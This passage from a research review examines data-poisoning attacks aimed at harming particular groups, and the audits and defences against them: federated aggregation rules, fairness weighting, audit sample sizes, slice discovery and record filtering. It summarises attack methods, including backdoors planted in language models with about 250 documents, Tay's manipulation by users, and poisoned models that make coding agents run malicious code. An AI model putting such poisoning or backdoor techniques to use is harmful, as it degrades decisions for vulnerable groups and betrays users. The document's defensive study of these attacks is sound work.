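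Weighting by size can also give one participant complete control. The largest skin clinic holds 53% of the images, so the size-weighted median is always its update and the other five clinics have no effect. Accuracy at the second-largest clinic was 43% with this median, compared with 74% with a size-weighted average.

A robust rule can even make a subtle attack worse. Malkani tested an attacker whose updates stay within the normal spread of honest ones, one standard deviation from their mean. On the heart data, the attack hardly affected accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital under ordinary averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median. Excluding a suspected attacker can also do harm if the suspicion is wrong. Under the median, accuracy at the other three heart hospitals fell by 19 points when Cleveland, the largest, took no part.

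The conflict is sharpest when the server gives more influence to participants whom the model serves badly. One such method multiplies each update by the participant's loss. An update of 0.4 could then come from a hospital with a change of 0.2 and a loss of 2, from one with a change of 0.8 and a loss of 0.5, or from an attacker who made the number up. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that discards the largest updates. Across four image and text datasets, it rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest participants with the highest losses. If it always made the maximum of four rejections a round, that is roughly twice the rate for honest participants overall. It also let through about a third of the malicious updates.

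The paper's own method, FUSE, rejected at most 10% of those honest updates and at least 86% of the malicious ones. The server needs a small trusted set of labelled examples to work out what an honest update for each class should look like. FUSE's guarantees allow an honest participant to have an unusual mixture of classes, but they assume that each class looks the same everywhere, and pneumonia may look different in a child than in an 80-year-old. The seven attacks in the test targeted accuracy, so it is unclear how well FUSE would catch an attack on fairness.

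### Weighting participants by their fairness

Fairis, which Trivedi and colleagues published in August 2026, weights participants by a direct measure of fairness rather than by the size or direction of their updates. Each participant measures the equal opportunity gap F of its own model on its own data and reports it to the server. The server gives that participant a weight proportional to η − F, where η is a setting slightly above 1. It also clips every update.

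If three banks have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18, and η = 1.01, their scores are 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83. These add up to 1.78, so the banks' weights are 9%, 44% and 47%. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the more biased a participant's model is, the less it can change the shared model, both for single attackers and for groups of attackers that make up less than half of the participants. They also prove that no participant's weight reaches zero. FairFed doesn't guarantee this, and in one of their tests it excluded a participant completely.

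The proof limits the attacker's weight but doesn't guarantee fairer decisions for honest banks' customers, and in the experiments their decisions were sometimes no fairer. With three participants and a strong attack on Taiwanese credit card data, Fairis cut the attacker's weight from an equal share of 33% to 5%, and the honest participants' average gap was 0.41, compared with 0.54 under equal weights. On Adult, the attacker's weight fell to 18%, but the honest participants' gap was slightly larger, at 0.51 compared with 0.48. These results are averages of only three runs, which varied widely.

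Strong attacks also lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by 11 to 20 points, which a server might detect. A weaker attack on the Taiwanese data lowered it by less than one point, and Fairis still reduced the attacker's weight to 20%. On Adult, Fairis gave weaker attackers slightly more than an equal share of the weight, because the honest participants' models were even more biased than the attackers'. Trivedi and colleagues didn't test Fairis against FairTrade, and they call that comparison the most important experiment missing from their paper.

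They tested the weakness they had proved in FairFed, which lets an attacker gain weight by keeping his fairness gap near the average. On German Credit, he gained less than two percentage points of weight and caused only about a fifth of the bias he could otherwise have achieved. When the honest participants are fair, an attacker who stays near their average has to be nearly fair too.

Fairis depends on participants reporting their gaps honestly, and the server has no validation data to check them against. If the most biased of the three banks reported a gap of zero, its weight would rise from 9% to 38%, more than either honest bank's. An attacker trying to corrupt the model would presumably also misreport its gap. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this as the scheme's most serious limitation, and suggest using cryptographic proofs that a participant calculated its score correctly.

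Fairness scores can also mislead when participants report them honestly. If a bank has only ten creditworthy minority applicants, one changed decision moves its reported gap by about 10 percentage points. On German Credit, the participants' models fitted their small training sets perfectly, so every participant reported a gap of zero and Fairis gave them equal weights. Measuring the gap on records held back from training would avoid this, but it would leave even fewer minority applicants to count.

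A gap can also appear only when the banks' data are combined. Suppose one bank has 99 creditworthy men and one creditworthy woman among its applicants, and the model approves them all. Another has one creditworthy man and 99 creditworthy women, and the model refuses them all. Each bank truthfully reports a gap of zero, but across both banks the model approves 99% of the men and 1% of the women. To detect this gap, the server would need counts from each bank or a trusted test set of its own. If nearly all the members of a group are customers of one bank, most of that group's test records would have to come from the same bank that the test is meant to check.

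## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The attacks described so far were all experiments. People have also poisoned working systems, but nobody in the cases below set out to make a model's decisions worse for one group. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) looked for real attacks, mainly in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE. They found no poisoning by an attacker with only partial or minimal knowledge of the victim's model. They left out attacks that people carried out by hand, including the most famous case.

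### Cases on record

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS records, reports that users coordinated to feed it racist language. They exploited a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, and Tay later used similar language with people who had not provoked it. The cause is well established, and the insults were aimed at protected groups. But Tay made no decisions about anyone, so it had no approval or error rates that the attack could make unequal.

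In 2020 the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, somebody had submitted many near-identical samples to a malware-sharing platform within a short time. Detectors that learn from such a platform could pick up false patterns, but the submissions don't prove that any detector did. The culprit is unknown, and the case doesn't involve a protected group.

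Other reports describe weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed online stores of packaged software. About 70% let outsiders change the contents, and 1,453 AI models were at risk. These figures measure what an attacker could have reached, although Trend Micro calls its case study a real-world poisoning attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and downloaded models can make coding agents run malicious code, which endangers everyone who uses the agents.

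The clearest harm to a protected group was accidental. In 2015 Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. Raff and colleagues mention this alongside Tay as the work of people looking for flaws, but in the usual account a user came across the label on his own photographs.

### Why an empty record proves little

An attack on fairness becomes public only if somebody notices the harm, works out that it was deliberate and publishes the case. Suppose attackers had poisoned 100 models against some group. If one owner in ten noticed the harm, a quarter of those recognised an attack and a fifth of those published it, each attack would have a 0.5% chance of becoming public, and there would be a 61% chance that none of the 100 did. If the proportion were a half at every stage, at least one attack would almost certainly become public.

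The true proportions are unknown but probably low. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) counts 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to December 2024, all submitted by journalists, users and researchers. A refused borrower sees only one refusal, which is harder to recognise as an incident than a chatbot's insults. Few people inside companies are looking for attacks. Raff and colleagues cite interviews with 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to making their models resistant to attack.

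Companies also have little reason to publish incidents. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones but covers only 32 AI security incidents. MITRE (2024) set up a scheme for trusted contributors to share anonymised incidents, which may reveal more cases to members but adds little to what the public can see. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, says that none of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens.

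None of this is evidence that attacks on fairness do happen. The record would be just as empty if nobody had ever tried one.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

An accident at Equifax, a large US credit bureau, shows how far a corrupted score can spread before the public hears of it. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that supplies credit scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that "test code" had entered the live system. The server then calculated some facts about borrowers, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment, as of a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring models were sound, but they received wrong inputs until 8 April.

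More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax puts the number of shifts of at least 25 points at "less than 300,000". The two figures are compatible because the CFPB counted only decreases, while shifts can include increases. About 51,000 of the people with lowered scores lived in Pennsylvania, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pa. AG settles lawsuit with credit reporting agency Equifax for inaccurate reports* (2024).

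National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax told lenders and insurers about the error by the summer. The public learned of it on 2 August, nearly four months after it was fixed, from a newspaper report and a company statement. Equifax said in the statement, quoted in Fortune (2022), that the vast majority of scores had not changed and that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision. The CFPB estimates that thousands may have been offered worse terms.

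Like an attack on fairness, the error hurt a minority of people and left most scores unchanged. It is unclear whether it hurt any protected group more than others, because these counts are broken down by the size of the shift or by state, not by race, sex or age. Such an error could easily affect some people more than others. If the fixed date had been six months in the past, a one-year-old account would have looked half its age, but a ten-year-old account only 5% younger. People with short credit histories might then have lost the most points.

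A second fault lasted much longer. In March 2022 another coding error duplicated debts in 46,400 credit files, all of them debts in collection that the consumers had already disputed. Equifax corrected the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 more, which its systems had been creating since at least January 2020. Some false entries could therefore have gone unnoticed for more than two years, even though people who dispute a debt are more likely than most to check their files.

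The CFPB also found that Equifax sometimes let companies that report debts overwrite information it might already have corrected. Borrowers' right to dispute an entry is one of the few checks on a dishonest lender that reports false defaults. That check is weak if the lender can restore the entry with its next batch of data.

### Who would gain?

Grosse and colleagues found that public reports contain too little detail about the companies and systems involved to allow a thorough study of attackers' motives. The best available substitute is to ask who would profit from an attack.

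A fraudster gains by making a model too generous to applicants like himself, and any harm to other people is a side effect. A rival lender could take on the creditworthy borrowers whom a poisoned model turns away, and might also benefit from a discrimination scandal at the lender it attacked. But the rival would need somebody inside that lender, and the legal risk would probably outweigh the value of a few hundred good customers.

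Attackers motivated by ideology don't need to profit. Tay's users are the closest example, and they succeeded because the chatbot learned from anyone who talked to it. Credit and diagnostic models rarely learn so directly from strangers, but an employee who maintains the records can already alter them. He might do so out of prejudice, over a grudge or for a bribe, and could explain the changes as mistakes.

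A developer who wants a biased model could also use poisoned data to disguise the bias. A court could find a written rule in the code that refuses one group, whereas skewed training data can have the same effect and look like bias inherited from the past. The developer could do this without falsifying anything, either by leaving out inconvenient records, like the weaker attacker in the work of Chang and colleagues, or by discovering an error that harms the group and deciding not to fix it. This last option requires no effort, and it is debatable whether it counts as an attack.

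### What practitioners see and fear

Surveys can pick up attacks that companies never disclose. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who work with machine learning and found that both poisoning and evasion occur in practice. But the respondents tended to confuse attacks with ordinary failures, so some of the reported attacks may have been accidents. Only about seven respondents worked in finance or insurance, and about 18 in healthcare.

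Some respondents feared that an attacker would introduce bias into their models, but they seemed more worried about conventional security threats. The survey also cites the interviews with 28 organisations, in which poisoning was the largest concern. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) attributes industry's worry about poisoning and model theft to the money and bad publicity at stake. Such worry is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

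*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers' assumptions with practice by surveying 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. About 72% said that third parties had no access to the training data, and 7% said that it was public. Yet in 13 of 16 poisoning papers that an earlier review examined, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data, and in the other three the share was higher.

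Closed data can still contain material from public sources, which an outsider could poison before the company collects it. About 30% of all respondents used no public data, and another 20% drew less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most about 11% drew between 10% and 30%, the range researchers study most. Outsiders could therefore usually influence either very little of the data or a great deal.

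These figures cover only what third parties can reach, so they understate the danger from insiders. They also exclude backdoors that arrive in a model from outside the company, which don't require access to the company's data. About 48% of respondents fine-tuned a model from a third party, and such a model could already contain a backdoor.

### Do the experiments assume too much?

Raff and colleagues make the strongest case against worrying about poisoning. They calculate risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and rate poisoning "unrealistic" or "impractical" for the average company because they judge the probability to be near zero, though they did not measure it. They argue that poisoning often fails in more thorough tests, that a company can return to an earlier copy of its data, and that an attacker who must alter a lot of data could put his effort to better use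 elsewhere.

Raff and colleagues also point out that an attacker often has an easier way to get the same result. Someone who wants a patient misdiagnosed would find it simpler to change the medical record than to alter the scan. This is convincing for a single patient, but an attacker who wants to harm every future patient in a group would have to change record after record, which a poisoned model would make unnecessary. They limit their ratings to the average company and acknowledge that particular attackers may be a more realistic concern.

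*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) objects that most published attacks depend on calculating gradients, which real attackers may not do. This applies to the attack by Solans and colleagues, but an attacker can copy real borrowers' records and give them the opposite label, or change "pneumonia" to "no finding", without calculating gradients. The objection about the quantity of poisoned data is stronger against the experiments with a poisoning rate of 50% than against the attacks on narrower groups, some of which needed about 1% or less.

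### The 250-document result

The argument that attacks need too much poisoned data has become much weaker for large language models. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

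The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

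An outsider could plausibly place that many documents. PromptRiskDB summarises research on datasets that consist of links to web pages. For ten popular datasets, an attacker could buy enough expired domains among the links to replace part of the content with poison. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27% of one common training collection, well over a thousand times the share that succeeded against their largest models.

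The finding has since reached the business press, where Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns companies that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. The experiments support this for simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, but more complicated ones may need more poisoned files. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model is small by 2026 standards.

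The result does not carry over to attacks that use no trigger, because genuine labels from the same group counteract their false ones. Group-specific backdoors are harder to judge because they have a rare trigger, but the model must also learn which people to leave unaffected, which required a higher poisoning rate in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor that distinguishes between groups, so their 250 documents may be too few for one that does.

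## Which tests reveal harm aimed at one group?

To find out whether a model harms one group, its owner should first set the decision threshold (the score at which the model raises an alarm or refuses a loan) to the value staff use in practice. The owner should then measure error rates at that threshold for each group and for combinations of groups, with a confidence interval around each rate to show how much chance could have affected it. The owner can compare the results with those of an earlier model and of a model trained on data that no attacker could reach.

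The first step is to choose a threshold, because the same scores give different gaps between groups at different thresholds. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) sets it so that 20% of patients without the disease get a false alarm. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* picks the threshold with the highest sum of true positive and true negative rates. Either threshold may differ from the one a hospital uses. An auditor who chose a separate threshold for each group could even miss the harm in the pneumonia attack, because that attack worked by lowering every child's score.

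### Good rankings, unequal decisions

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be equal in two groups even if one group's scores are higher overall. To test how often this happens, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine public image networks and compared race groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier had a significant race difference in AUROC at either hospital. But at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap in this rate between the highest and lowest group was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

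This contrast is partly due to the number of images behind each measure. Most X-rays don't show any given disease, so a false positive rate is calculated from many images, while the AUROC and the false negative rate depend on the few that do show it. At the first hospital, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance. No classifier had a significant race gap in its false negative rate at either hospital, although a threshold that is too low for a group's scores should affect both error rates. An audit can therefore detect unequal false positive rates but miss unequal underdiagnosis in the same data.

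A single AUROC for all patients is even less informative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits it into comparisons of ill and healthy patients within each group and between groups. If a group supplies 4% of the ill patients and 4% of the healthy ones, only 0.16% of the comparisons are within that group. Separate AUROCs for each group can also mislead. According to *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), a model may serve one group better at one threshold and another group better at a different one, and these differences cancel out in the AUROC.

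Auditors should also compare groups within each hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, the median race gap in false positive rates was 21 points, well above the gap within either hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and 77% of the Asian patients from the other, so some of the apparent race gap was a difference between hospitals.

### How many patients does it take?

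Suppose a model misses 20% of the ill patients in one group and 10% in another. A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the groups don't differ. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. The number of ill patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Here n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200.

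If only 5% of patients have the disease, the auditor has to test about 3,900 people in each group to find that many. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that includes this step and also allows for groups of different sizes. The total depends heavily on how the auditor finds the patients:

| How the auditor chooses patients | Patients needed in all |
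|---|---|
| Confirmed cases only, 200 from each group | 400 |
| Equal numbers from each group, ill or not | 7,800 |
| All arrivals, until a group that makes up 4% of them has supplied 3,900 | 98,000 |
| All arrivals, comparing the 4% group with everybody else | 64,000 |

The last plan needs about 2,600 people from the small group, instead of the 3,900 in the plan above it, because the rate for everybody else is then almost exact. Selecting confirmed cases needs far fewer patients, but the hospital must identify them without using the model, for instance from CT scans or laboratory tests. Otherwise it would tend to leave out the patients the model missed.

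Detecting smaller differences requires many more patients. Telling 15% from 10% requires about 680 ill patients in each group, or about 13,700 people per group at 5% prevalence. A lender comparing approval rates has an easier task, because it can use data from every applicant and doesn't need to know who would have repaid. In Singh and colleagues' example using US census data, testing for a gap in true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a demographic parity gap.

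Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates that if a model refuses 40% of people overall, at least eight people in a group of ten must be refused before the result counts as evidence of unfairness. In a group of three, all three would be refused by chance about 6% of the time.

A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited artificial patient records in which they had planted disparities. Whether a gap reached significance depended less on its absolute size than on how it compared with the smallest gap the audit could detect in that group. They recommend no single fix, but an auditor can at least publish that smallest detectable gap beside each result. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own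 model might assume the model is unfair until it can show from the data that the gap is below a stated limit. A small sample would then make it harder, rather than easier, for the company to conclude that its model is fair.

Treating repeated X-rays of the same patient as independent also makes an audit's results look more certain than they are. When Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients instead of single X-rays, the gap in false positive rates expected from chance alone was typically about twice as large.

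### Combinations of groups

Grouping people by more than one trait, such as sex and age, makes each group smaller but can reveal harm that disappears in an average over everyone who shares just one of them. In the 2025 radiology study, the vision-language model wrongly answered "no finding" about 20 percentage points more often for ill women aged 18 to 40 than for ill women over 80. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

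*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports other gaps based on much less data. In a Spanish collection, the widest gap between men and women was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. The published confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 is far too narrow. Even if half of those images were of women and the model had missed nobody of one sex, the interval should extend about 12 points either way. The study also reports an age gap of 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, from 163 images. That means the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other, which is most likely when one group has very few images.

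These are also the largest of 48 gaps for each trait, so they probably overstate the true gaps. The gap between the best and worst groups is also biased upward because it can never be negative. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore calculated how large a gap chance alone would produce. For AUROC at the first hospital, the typical observed gap was 0.060 and the gap expected by chance was 0.046. For the false positive rate, the figures were 0.118 and 0.038.

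Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Kulkarni and colleagues used 17 groups. If a model treated everyone equally and an auditor ran an independent test on each group at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. With 100 groups, the auditor should expect about five false alarms.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 17 groups, the level falls to 0.3%, and the number of ill patients needed in each group rises from 200 to about 365. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. An auditor can also search for suspicious groups in one half of the data and test only the worst few in the other half. All these methods lose some power to detect real harm, which helps an attacker who needs to hide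 harm to only one group.

### Comparing the model with another

As the pneumonia attack showed, comparing a group with its own past results can reveal harm that a comparison between groups misses. It can also take fewer patients, because the hospital can run both models on the same people. Suppose the old model missed 10% of a group's ill patients and the new one misses 20%. The number of patients needed depends on how many one model catches and the other misses. If the new model misses nearly everyone the old one missed, plus another 10% of the group's ill patients, about 90 ill patients from that group are enough for the usual power and significance. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the number is about 200. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* recommends McNemar's test for such paired results. The ordinary test for two separate samples would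 lose the advantage because it ignores the pairing.

An earlier model is a poor reference if an attacker had already poisoned it or adds a little poison at each retraining. In that case, the owner can train a reference model on a smaller set of records from a trusted source. Models trained on less data often do worse for small groups, so a fair comparison requires a second model trained on an equally small random sample of the suspect data. If the performance gap between groups is larger in the second model, that would suggest the suspect data is the cause.

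A model's gaps between groups can also be compared with those in human decisions. In the 2025 radiology study, the model had wider gaps than the average of three radiologists who read the same 666 X-rays. This comparison can show that a model adds to existing inequality, but the radiologists' own gaps may already be unjust.

Hospitals can also track a group's error rate over time with a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. When Roy and colleagues tried this on their artificial records, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated patients happened to be in the data than on the disease. A limit that worked well for one set of patients did not work well for another.

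### Labels from a source the attacker could not reach

All these comparisons depend on knowing who was really ill. Suppose an insider alters the software that turns radiologists' reports into labels, so that it labels faint pneumonia in women as "no finding". The hospital uses this software to label both its training and test data. The test set includes 200 women with pneumonia, 80 of whom have faint cases. The model learns the false rule and misses 76 of these 80, along with 12 of the other 120.

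| | True labels | Labels from the altered software |
|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 200 | 120 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 88 | 12 |
| False negative rate for women | 44% | 10% |
| False negative rate for men | 10% | 10% |

The audit finds no gap because the false labels fall on almost the same women whom the model misses. If the software had mislabelled 80 of the 200 women with pneumonia in the test set at random, the model would still miss about 44% of the 120 still labelled correctly, and the audit would find the harm. In both cases, the recorded number of women with pneumonia drops by 40%, so it is worth comparing the frequency of each label in each group with its frequency in earlier years.

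Statistical corrections can't fully replace good labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines COMPAS, where some people recorded as not reoffending may never have been caught. It calculates how high or low the true AUROC could be, given an assumed number of such people. The range is very wide unless one also assumes which scores those people had.

Some chest X-ray collections already take their test labels from a different source than their training labels. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), software extracted CheXpert's training labels from written reports, but radiologists labelled its 500 test studies by hand. Five experts agreed on each label for the 3,000 test images in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. Someone who altered the software that labels the training data would not affect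 test labels made this way.

Test sets labelled by experts are small because expert labels are expensive. If a group makes up 4% of 500 patients and 5% of that group has pneumonia, the set contains one pneumonia case from that group. A hospital would do better to use the experts' time on confirmed cases from the groups it most needs to check. It should also protect the field that records each patient's group, since an attacker who can edit it can move patients the model missed into a larger group, where they hardly affect the miss rate.

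### Finding groups that nobody named

Counting errors by sex, age and race can miss an attack on a group defined in some other way, such as the clusters that Jagielski and colleagues targeted. *Slice discovery* methods search for such groups automatically. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a process in which a neural network first turns each input into a list of numbers. An algorithm then usually groups similar inputs into clusters, and the auditor ranks these "slices" by how badly the model performs on them. A widely used method, *Domino* (2022), counts a slice as badly served if the model performs worse on it than on the rest of the data by more than a chosen margin.

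Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version of Domino on chest X-rays and skin photographs. They first planted a failure by adding a false hospital tag to training images, mostly those of diseased patients. The search found the resulting gap without information about the tag. On real X-rays, it found slices where the model was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% on most slices. Dividing patients by recorded traits revealed no gaps that large. The slices did not match sex, age or ethnicity, so the search complements a demographic audit but can't replace it.

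The most extreme result was 5% accuracy on a slice of 738 skin photographs, only 17 of which showed a malignant lesion. The method groups images partly by the model's own predictions, so this slice probably consists of images that the model predicted were malignant. Where cancer is rare, most such predictions are wrong even if the model is useful, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran the test closest to a poisoning attack in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers. For one, they flipped 30% of the positive labels among images taken from the front. They then counted how many of the ten images most typical of a slice belonged to the group with the planted failure, and compared this with the group's share of all misclassified images.

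| Planted failure | Search using images only | Best search | All misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| False link between a medical device and a healthy label | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Too few training images from the side | 62% | 91% | 30% |
| Flipped labels | 67% | 74% | 67% |

Searching the images alone for flipped labels was no better than looking at the model's mistakes. The best search used the written reports and technical records instead, and only three of the seven versions beat that baseline. Results improved when the planted group made up 30% of the test images rather than 20%, but many targeted groups would be much smaller than 20%. Liu and colleagues reported the best of five slices each time, judged against the known answer, which a real auditor would not have.

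*Multicalibration* checks whether scores mean the same thing in every group. In a calibrated model, for example, about 30% of the patients who score 0.3 have the disease. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) extended calibration to every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. It proved that a model can come close to meeting this requirement for any collection of reasonably large groups without becoming much more complicated than the descriptions of the groups.

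This check is well suited to detecting the pneumonia attack. In the earlier calculation with three quarters of the labels flipped, 80% of the children who scored 0.2 would have pneumonia, four times the predicted rate. The auditor needs trusted labels, because a model recalibrated on the poisoned ones would learn the false scores again.

Older methods needed someone to list the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the relevant characteristics and the model's scores to build small decision trees that find where the scores are wrong. It corrects those scores and repeats the process until the results on separate data stop improving. Meta uses the method in hundreds of models, and in live tests it beat a standard whole-population correction on 24 of 27 models. The tests measured ordinary prediction quality and included no planted attacks, so they don't show how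 often the method would find one.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) had less success with earlier methods in more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets, including credit default and mortgage records. On tabular data, the methods did not improve calibration for the worst-calibrated group when applied to simple neural networks, which were already well calibrated. The methods worked best with large amounts of data and needed careful tuning. Hansen and colleagues also note that every imperfect model fails on some group, even if that group is just the people it gets wrong. A search is therefore informative only if it is limited to groups that somebody could describe in advance.

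*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that the number of records needed to learn a multicalibrated model rises with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many records. For some collections of groups, calculating this error for a model someone else trained is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one. An auditor can partly avoid this difficulty by fitting a correction like Meta's and testing it on new trusted records. If the correction clearly improves predictions for some people, the original model was badly calibrated for them, but if it doesn't, it may have missed a problem.

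### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets lack the information a demographic audit needs. Three of the five X-ray collections in the 2025 radiology study don't record race, and the researchers left out images with missing demographic details. The people with missing details may be the ones the model harms. An auditor can check for this by treating "not recorded" as a group of its own.

Testers can also infer a person's group from the image, or from a name and address. In the same study, a simple classifier built on the model's internal representation identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A classifier of about that quality might pick out 70% of a group's members and wrongly include 30% of everyone else.

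Suppose the group makes up 100 of 1,000 ill patients, and the model misses 20% of them and 10% of the others. A classifier used to infer group membership assigns 70 true members and 270 other people to the group. The model misses 14 + 27 = 41 of these 340 patients, or 12.1%, and 69 of the remaining 660, or 10.5%. The measured gap is therefore 1.6 points instead of 10, and detecting it would take about 6,000 ill patients in each inferred group instead of 200. An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the measured gap, but the correction also multiplies its random error by about six.

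This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. In an attack on images they may be related, because the poisoned model must also recognise the group from the picture. The patients it harms may then be those the classifier identifies correctly, so the measured gap would shrink less than calculated. Asking a few hundred patients with confirmed disease to state their group would usually give a clearer answer than using the classifier to guess it for thousands.

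### What these tests leave open

No test described here can distinguish an attack from ordinary bias. The classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested had large gaps between groups without any attack, and the gaps appeared even when the image network had random, untrained parameters. An attacker who widened such a gap by a few points would leave nothing unusual in the final figures.

Software for diagnosing the cause of a gap needs to be used with caution. Roy and colleagues tested a tool that determines whether a gap comes from the model's use of stand-ins for group membership or from inconsistent labels. It was right in all 144 cases when they specified the correct stand-in columns. When they specified the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of stand-ins caused the gap, and it gave no warning.

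Tests on clean inputs also can't rule out a backdoor, however many groups they cover. An auditor could look for a trigger by splitting the test data by combinations of values as well as by group. But the loan records that Pleiter and colleagues attacked have 68 fields, which gives 50,116 ways to choose three of them before considering any values. Testing each choice once at the 5% significance level would produce about 2,500 false alarms and still miss the researchers' trigger, which combined three common values that never appeared together in a clean record.

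## Can tampering be found or removed, and who bears the cost of the defences?

An owner who suspects poisoning can filter the training data, repair the finished model, or train in a way that limits how much a few records can affect the model. Most filters look for records that differ from the rest. Cinà and colleagues explain that poison resembling the genuine data would have no effect on training, so effective poison should look unusual. But members of a small group also look unusual, and an attacker can hide poisoned records among theirs by copying their records and changing only the labels.

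### Deleting unusual records

The simplest filter calculates the average record for each label and deletes the records furthest from it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) gives the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data.

Suppose a filter uses one feature, scaled so that the majority averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The minority makes up 10% of the data and averages 2, with the same spread, so the overall average is 0.2. If the filter deletes every record more than 2.5 away from that average, it removes about 1.4% of the majority and 24% of the minority. If an attacker has copied minority records and flipped their labels, and the averages are the same for both labels, the filter also removes 24% of the copies. The ratio of poisoned to genuine records in the group therefore doesn't change, so the minority loses about a quarter of its data without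 gaining any protection.

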